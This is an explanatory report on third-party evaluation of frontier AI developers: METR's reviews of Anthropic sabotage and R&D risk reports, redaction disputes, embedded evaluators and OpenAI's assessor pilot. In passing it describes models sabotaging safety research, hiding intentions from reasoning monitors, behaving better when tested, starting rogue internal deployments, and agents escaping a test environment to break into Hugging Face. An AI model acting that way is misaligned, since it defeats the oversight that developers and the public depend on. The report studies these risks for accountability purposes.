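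### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reported. In November 2026, Amodei outlined tougher legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training.

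This is an outline that Congress would have to turn into a bill. The drafters would need to decide whether the government or the company appoints the embedded evaluators, which records the evaluators can open, and who settles disputes over what they publish. These choices would matter more than in an ordinary audit because embedded evaluators see far more than visiting auditors do and depend daily on the cooperation of the people they are checking. Anthropic and OpenAI have already pledged to host outside evaluators without a law requiring it, on terms the companies can set themselves.

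Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term that usually describes an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Sacks had welcomed the accord in September as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The charge has some basis, since Anthropic can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and costly rules often favour leading companies. But a law can exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, defended that bill on the grounds that it covers only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. A power to block training would also be an odd thing for Anthropic to seek for commercial advantage, since the government could use it against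 Anthropic.

Capture is more likely to happen through the evaluators. A firm that hopes a developer will rehire it has a reason to write a lenient report, and confidentiality makes that leniency hard for outsiders to detect. The risk is greater under the accord that Sacks praised than under a law with licensed verifiers, because the accord lets companies choose their auditors and no licensing body checks the choice.

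## METR's reviews of company risk reports, 2025 to mid-2026

Before they signed the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had shown confidential material to METR, an outside evaluator, on terms they had negotiated themselves. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It publishes the conditions it accepts along with its conclusions, so its record is good evidence of what access an evaluator can get just by asking.

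METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in late 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its more recent reviews check developers' claims, as an auditor would, but METR has no legal power to demand evidence.

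### How a confidential document review works

The developer writes a risk report, which argues that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It gives the full text to a small team at METR and shows which passages it plans to remove before publication. The team asks questions, and the developer may answer them or revise the report. METR then writes a public review of the argument and the redactions. Because METR has signed a nondisclosure agreement, the developer reads the review before METR publishes it.

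METR describes the nature and scope of the redactions, says whether it accepts the developer's stated reasons for them, and weighs the developer's interests against the public's interest in transparency. It also says whether any redacted passage is material to its disagreements with the report. METR has read the redacted passages, so it can tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

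The developer still builds the case and chooses most of the evidence, though METR can ask for more.

### October 2025: an answer that turned out to be wrong

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the data used to train its successors.

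METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and its internal evidence that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not quietly reduced any of the dangerous abilities under test and that Anthropic knew of nothing else researchers would consider essential. METR asked the company to let its employees read the answers so that anyone who knew of an error could object. It then arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By the time of publication, it had interviewed only one and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

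Anthropic revised parts of its risk report after METR questioned one of its answers. The report relied partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This reasoning is weaker evidence if the developer has penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, because the model may have learned to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible.

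This is the best result of the three reviews, because a reader of the public report could not have caught the mistake. But METR caught it by asking a question, which Anthropic chose to investigate honestly. METR mentions no penalty for a false answer, whereas the European Commission can fine a developer under the AI Act for giving it incorrect information.

Anthropic's redactions were fairly small. They covered how it filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ from one another, and the state of its internal research. METR found the redactions justified on balance and considered only two sets of redacted details material to its assessment. These were an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing) went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At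 METR's suggestion, the public report stated that Anthropic had shared this information. METR could not directly verify the compute estimates.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It relied on redacted information to extend that conclusion to Opus 4.1, so the confidential access affected its conclusion about that model. For Opus 4, the access mostly changed how well the report supported its claims. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

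### March 2026: more than two dozen questions

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company again shared the full text and a draft internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions.

The public version had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR noted that one of these contained commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth as protecting public safety, and METR would have added operational security to that label. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside, but that publishing any of the five would not have added much to the public's understanding of the risk.

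The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. Private answers mattered more, at least for individual objections. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them, and that a basic human review had found nothing more worrying in that group. After learning this and other details of the scans, METR downgraded an objection from significant to minor.

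Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. In another answer, it then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

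METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about the company's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might recognise a test and behave better during it. METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was publicly available, but only after the model's release.

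Anthropic could veto the whole review. In practice, METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between models, and disclosed the change. Anthropic also let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, which made the veto less dangerous because outsiders would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove secrets from a review but not block it.

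Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, so METR published reviews of both versions. The revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommended reading the review of the original report, which shows what the company got wrong before outside review.

### May 2026: evidence that did not support the conclusion

METR's third review was much more critical. It examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

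METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a confidential supplement from Anthropic. The supplement contained an internal review of the risk report, some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, the questions from a survey, and details of follow-up conversations with respondents.

The questions revealed a serious weakness in the survey. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was close to zero would have given the same answer. METR also thought the wording might steer people towards low estimates, because it stated that the survey would help to rule out a higher risk level and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

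Five of the 16 employees had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But it told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one had not answered. METR had repeated the error in March when, relying on Anthropic's published account, it wrote that all five had changed their answers.

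In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) said that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low, and that it would likely have disagreed with this conclusion on that evidence alone. METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate research in a key field. The confidential material also supported the conclusion but was not enough by itself.

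A company could quote only the second part. The first probably deserves more weight, because it concerns the quality of the company's safety case, and the next model will not come with months of reassuring experience.

This section of the report summarised internal evidence and had no redactions for METR to judge. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of that evidence. California's SB 53 has the same gap for material that a company omits rather than redacts. Anthropic again had a veto and did not use it.

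### Four companies in one report

During these reviews, METR tried a different format with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, making its own assessment instead of criticising a company's case. It examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

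Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company's AI was improving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the evidence included incidents companies had reported privately, details of the models' architecture, and statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. The October review shows that a company can be wrong about its own training, so such statements need checking.

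METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about all four. The public report is more than 300 pages long, according to the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements (Neal & Leroy, 2026). The companies received a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

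Any company could withdraw without this being made public until it had approved the use of its information. This option protects companies that fear a bad result and may have persuaded some to join. But readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If the companies with the worst results were the most likely to withdraw, the report would make the industry look safer than it is.

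The exit would also have let any company in the pilot keep its own part in the report secret, though none could block the report itself. Anthropic could have blocked METR's earlier reviews, but people would have known that a review existed.

METR opened the report by stating that, except where noted, no company had removed information important to METR's conclusions. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public detail about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR called this a subjective judgement and said that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. The statement is useful, but a reader interested in a different risk can't assume that nothing relevant to it is missing.

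METR also admitted that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason and set "a relatively high bar" for disputing redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Leaving out weak and marginal claims is ordinary editing. The high bar for disputing redactions is more worrying, because the redaction statement depends on METR's judgement of the same passages. The admission shows which way METR may lean, though not how far, and gives outsiders some reason to question its independence. METR stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability" and called for clearer rules on what companies must disclose. It has since run a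 second exercise, dated August to October 2026 in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### How METR protects what it receives

An evaluator working with rival developers has to keep each one's secrets from the others as well as from the public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. Labels on documents and chat channels show which level applies.

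The strictest rules cover unreleased models. METR gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean. Only the researchers testing a model can see its answers, and they work on a separate, secret copy of METR's code. Logins require security keys or similar hardware, and most services accept logins only from approved devices.

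METR also trains new employees one-to-one, using mock questioning to practise deflecting sensitive questions. It warns them about less obvious leaks, including the names of calendar events on meeting-room displays, bets on prediction markets, and telling someone that METR does not have access to a model. If staff deny having access to every model but one, listeners can infer that METR has access to that one.

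These rules also limit what METR employees can say publicly. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a particular element. But outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no company has a model close to performing some task, because listeners might take this as inside knowledge. As a result, the people best placed to correct a false public claim about AI may have to stay silent.

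### Two security incidents

In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An app on the server, largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently switched off its login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key, a code that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits that the models' developer had given METR for free.

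METR was slow to notice because its tests often involve heavy use and strange error messages, and it had no bill to alert it or spending limit to stop the attacker. But its internal barriers worked: the researcher had no access to sensitive material, so the stolen key gave access only to models that were already public.

The second incident came closer to exposing companies' secrets. In early May, the month METR published the pilot report, attackers began probing its systems and trying to trick its staff. They seemed to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models. During the same period, METR accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public website. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly included some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it for a reward.

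The attackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or obtained non-public data. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and set up alerts for unusual use of keys.

Sensitive data ended up in the wrong database even though METR had a detailed policy, outside security advisers and a security certification. A developer could reasonably give this as a reason not to send an evaluator its most valuable secrets, but not as a reason to refuse all access. It can keep the material on its own machines and have the evaluator work on site, as Anthropic did when it hosted a METR researcher for three weeks.

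## METR inside Anthropic: wide access, heavily redacted evidence

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators much wider access than METR had received for its earlier reviews. The promise appeared in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which also urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei planned to place evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had started with a team from METR.

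On 5 November, METR published a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Faster progress might attract investors and worry regulators, so readers had more than one reason to want to see the evidence.

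### The terms announced on 15 October

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company made the arrangement. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but it says that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

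*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, workspace, and access to internal tools and systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment team. It encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend.

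Anthropic withholds a few predefined kinds of information, such as customers' data, privileged communications with its lawyers, and the architecture of its models. It explained that architectural details seldom matter to a risk assessment, and that evaluators, who also work with other companies, could leak them by accident. Where the details do matter, staff can share them with explicit approval. The six work under an enforceable contract, and an information barrier separates them from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

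METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain categories, and has the final say on whether a passage belongs to one. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. METR may also state what access it received.

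Accounts of these categories differ. Сизов gives customer data, privileged material and architecture as examples of what Anthropic can redact. 春夏冬 lists those three as things the evaluators don't receive at all, and gives direct reproduction of confidential intellectual property as an example of what Anthropic can redact. The difference matters because a company could classify far more of a report on its research as intellectual property than as customer data.

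Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels, and METR's team is the only one at the highest.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic decides a narrow study needs | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact defined categories, and the evaluator can comment on the redactions |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee would see | Same as level 2 |

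SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, got a lot of information from Anthropic without employee-like access. For the pilot review that SecureBio published in July, Anthropic gave it an unredacted risk report and a 110-page supplement, and answered more than 70 further questions over two months. But Anthropic could block or redact the review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access once a second review is finished.

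### How Anthropic chooses evaluators

Anthropic names four conditions for a good evaluation. Evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests go wrong when a model only pretends to be well behaved. They need independence, which means holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. They also need enough access to assess the risks and the freedom to publish what they find.

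Only expertise and independence help to choose between candidates, because the company grants the access and the freedom to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

Keeping evaluators independent is already difficult. Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or governments should eventually pay evaluators, but neither arrangement exists yet, so it will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but the unit that does this work may still want to keep Anthropic as a client.

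Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for access, but bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose them or decide which parts of their findings are too sensitive to publish.

### Eleven weeks of evidence on research speed

METR began studying Anthropic's research speed before Amodei's essay appeared. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it can do the research alone. The new study tried to measure that speed-up.

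METR's work at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. As usual, METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

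*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models and the dates when models became available to most employees. An outsider who tracks only public releases can't tell how long a model has already been helping to build its successor. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected.

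METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had grown in two periods:

acceleration = (growth per year since October 2025) / (growth per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

The result was 1.9, so a year of recent progress equalled almost two years at the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

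Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to "well-specified tasks", where someone can state clearly what counts as success. METR was unsure how far the gains extend to work where the hard part is deciding what to do.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

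A company can also speed up by hiring people or buying more computers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. Taken at face value, that estimate means AI alone had raised the rate of progress to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

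METR called the 80% a substantially uncertain guess, and the evidence it could describe publicly is not enough to determine the number. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try many more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

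METR gave the polls little weight because they measure how productive people feel. An experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day may still have to wait for a training run, or may yield nothing useful. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Other features of the study limit how far readers can rely on it. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

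Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and METR had no power to insist on it. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the question, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But the check would have provided useful evidence of how the company was balancing safety against speed while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

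### What METR could and could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction statement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it considered most informative. Anthropic said it had aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

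METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny names the kinds of evidence listed there that METR could not discuss. The comparison below sets them beside what METR published on similar questions.

| Question | What METR could discuss | What METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | Growth in benchmark scores, with several versions of the analysis | Key intermediate measures |
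| How much comes from better methods and not more computing? | Its conclusion that faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress, which is improvement in training methods |
| Will the acceleration continue? | General reasons why the true rate could be higher or lower | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

METR also gave no figures for how much each stage of training had sped up or how much of that speedup was due to AI.

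The missing evidence matters most for predictions, because whether progress will keep accelerating depends on the bottlenecks, while the benchmark scores give readers only a rough view of the recent past. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, understood the report to mean that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and regretted the redactions on that point. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR may be right about the bottlenecks, but readers have almost no evidence with which to check.

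METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it, so full publication would not have settled every question. This uncertainty strengthens the case for letting more experts see the evidence. If the evidence had supported one clear interpretation, METR's account would have been a better substitute for it.

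Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on X. McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR reported the company's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

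### Which terms applied to which work

Anthropic's October announcement described narrow categories of redaction, but three weeks later METR reported that the company could redact anything non-public. The November report probably came from a separate, earlier agreement, which would explain the difference without Anthropic having broken its promise.

| Work by METR | Could Anthropic block it? | What could Anthropic redact? |
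|---|---|---|
| Review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report, 20 October | Yes, but it did not | Any part, but it redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | METR's redaction statement mentions only redaction | Any non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Review of the section on automated research in the August risk report, 5 November | METR's redaction statement mentions only redaction | Any non-public information; METR described the redactions that mattered |
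| Publications by the team with employee-like access | No | Only information in defined categories, as judged by Anthropic |

METR explained that Anthropic had commissioned the October review before announcing the new terms, and that the reviewers had not had the access those terms described. It expected later work to run on different terms.

The evidence for the assessment of research speed is indirect but fairly strong. The work began two months before the announcement and ended two weeks after it. The right to redact "any non-public information" is much broader than a right to redact a few categories. The October contract excludes METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, which suggests the company regarded its other work with METR as separate.

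The November redactions are poor evidence of how Anthropic will behave under the October terms. They do show what it considers too sensitive to publish, and it might ask for similar redactions again. "Confidential intellectual property" could cover most of what Anthropic removed in November, narrow as it sounds, if it includes estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic would decide whether it does. METR's main protection would be its right to say that a redaction was unjustified.

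The October review shows why that right is useful. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. The private version of the risk report described real cases of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

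### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The public version of the August risk report contains a statement that is accurate but leaves out something important. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim that month.

METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It thought describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than calling it below two.

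The public wording matched the central estimate, but it would also have been true if the speed-up had been 1.2x. Readers could not tell from it that Anthropic thought the speed-up might already have passed 2x.

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing or other inputs. Days before METR's report came out, the company wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

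Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report. From the public version, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable, but METR measured acceleration against the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case METR's ratio would overstate the acceleration relative to the policy's baseline.

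METR's second November publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered an earlier date and was more cautious. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The figures behind the private estimate might have been useful to a competitor, but it is much harder to see how the admission that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two could have been. Anthropic could have published that doubt and kept the figures private. It allowed the wording to come out in November, about three months after the public report, even though it had the right to redact it.

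### Parliament asks for the full report

Three weeks after METR published its assessment, Liam Byrne wrote to Anthropic on behalf of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which he chairs. His letter of 27 November asked for the complete report by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

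On the day of the deadline, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White (2026) wrote that the company could not provide either because the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. This is in substance a trade-secret argument, although the letter does not use that term. White gave the same reason for all the redactions and did not go through them individually.

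White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, considered the findings serious, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". White described this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess. As evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, the letter cited Amodei's calls for a slower pace, including a proposed legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

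Byrne replied the same day with a narrower request, asking for a confidential copy of the unredacted report by 11 December. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it in confidence to a committee doing "essential scrutiny". Byrne wrote that the committee needs evidence to judge the risks to the country and to constituents. Byrne also thought that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

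Byrne's argument about confidential access is stronger than White's. White explains in the letter why Anthropic would not want its rivals to read the report, but not why a committee could not read it in private. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR, which also works with Anthropic's competitors.

White could have pointed out that METR's staff work under contract and can interpret technical data, whereas MPs would probably need advisers, and that each extra reader makes a leak more likely. A leak that sped up other developers could also harm the public, if Amodei is right that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. That would be a reason to limit the number of readers, and perhaps to let a technical adviser read the report on Anthropic's premises, but not to exclude the committee altogether.

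White mentioned Anthropic's work with the UK AI Security Institute, but did not offer to let the institute read the redacted evidence on the committee's behalf. That arrangement might be a workable compromise, since the institute already handles developers' confidential material and has the expertise to question METR's interpretation. But the institute depends on voluntary co-operation too, and Byrne cited no power to compel disclosure in the letter of 4 December. The European Commission, by contrast, could demand the same evidence if it needed it to assess Anthropic's compliance with the AI Act.

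## OpenAI's four outside assessors: limited access and conditions on publication

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do so too, and said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organisations will see more than OpenAI had shown outsiders before, but less than Altman promised.

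### How the promise became a pilot

OpenAI used to decide what outside testers saw and how much the public heard about their work. In July 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported testers' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked remotely with two versions of the model and could read the model's unedited reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it was bound by a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

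A month later, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models a company already uses internally, and these risks depend partly on how well the company monitors and restricts those models. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concluded that outsiders need "employee-equivalent access".

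OpenAI's next announcements, on 22 September, were vaguer than Altman's promise. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that outsiders would be able to assess models during training, but that OpenAI had named no partner and set no terms of access. The same day, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts.

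*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains two definitions that the principles rely on. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, such as "our monitor detects attempts to disable it". A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately, and it must state its assumptions and the risk that remains. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the case, whether staff followed the case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions. They would get grey-box access to test safeguards. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

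This is a sensible way to organise an audit, but it doesn't give assessors the kind of access employees have. Testing a claim requires only the material that bears on it, while an employee may come across a problem that nobody has made a claim about. If a company hasn't thought of a risk, it won't write a safety claim about it and may not give assessors the records that would reveal it.

### What each organisation will do

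The November agreements are closer to the September principles than to Altman's promise. OpenAI decides access "based on what each evaluation needs", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

| Organisation | Question | Access | Duration | Readers and publication |
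|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their developers' control, and would OpenAI notice? | First stage: selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, and some staff | Four months, with a team of six | The public, through two reports |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Models' internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | No fixed period in OpenAI's description | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; some findings published as work proceeds |
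| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Defined by the training run, not by dates | Findings can be published after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI and the public; a board committee gets the unredacted report |

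Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and it can accidentally reward bad behaviour. OpenAI selected a single reinforcement learning run for METR to assess, but METR would set its own priorities within that run and decide which experiments to repeat or extend. OpenAI had also preliminarily agreed to let METR conduct a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

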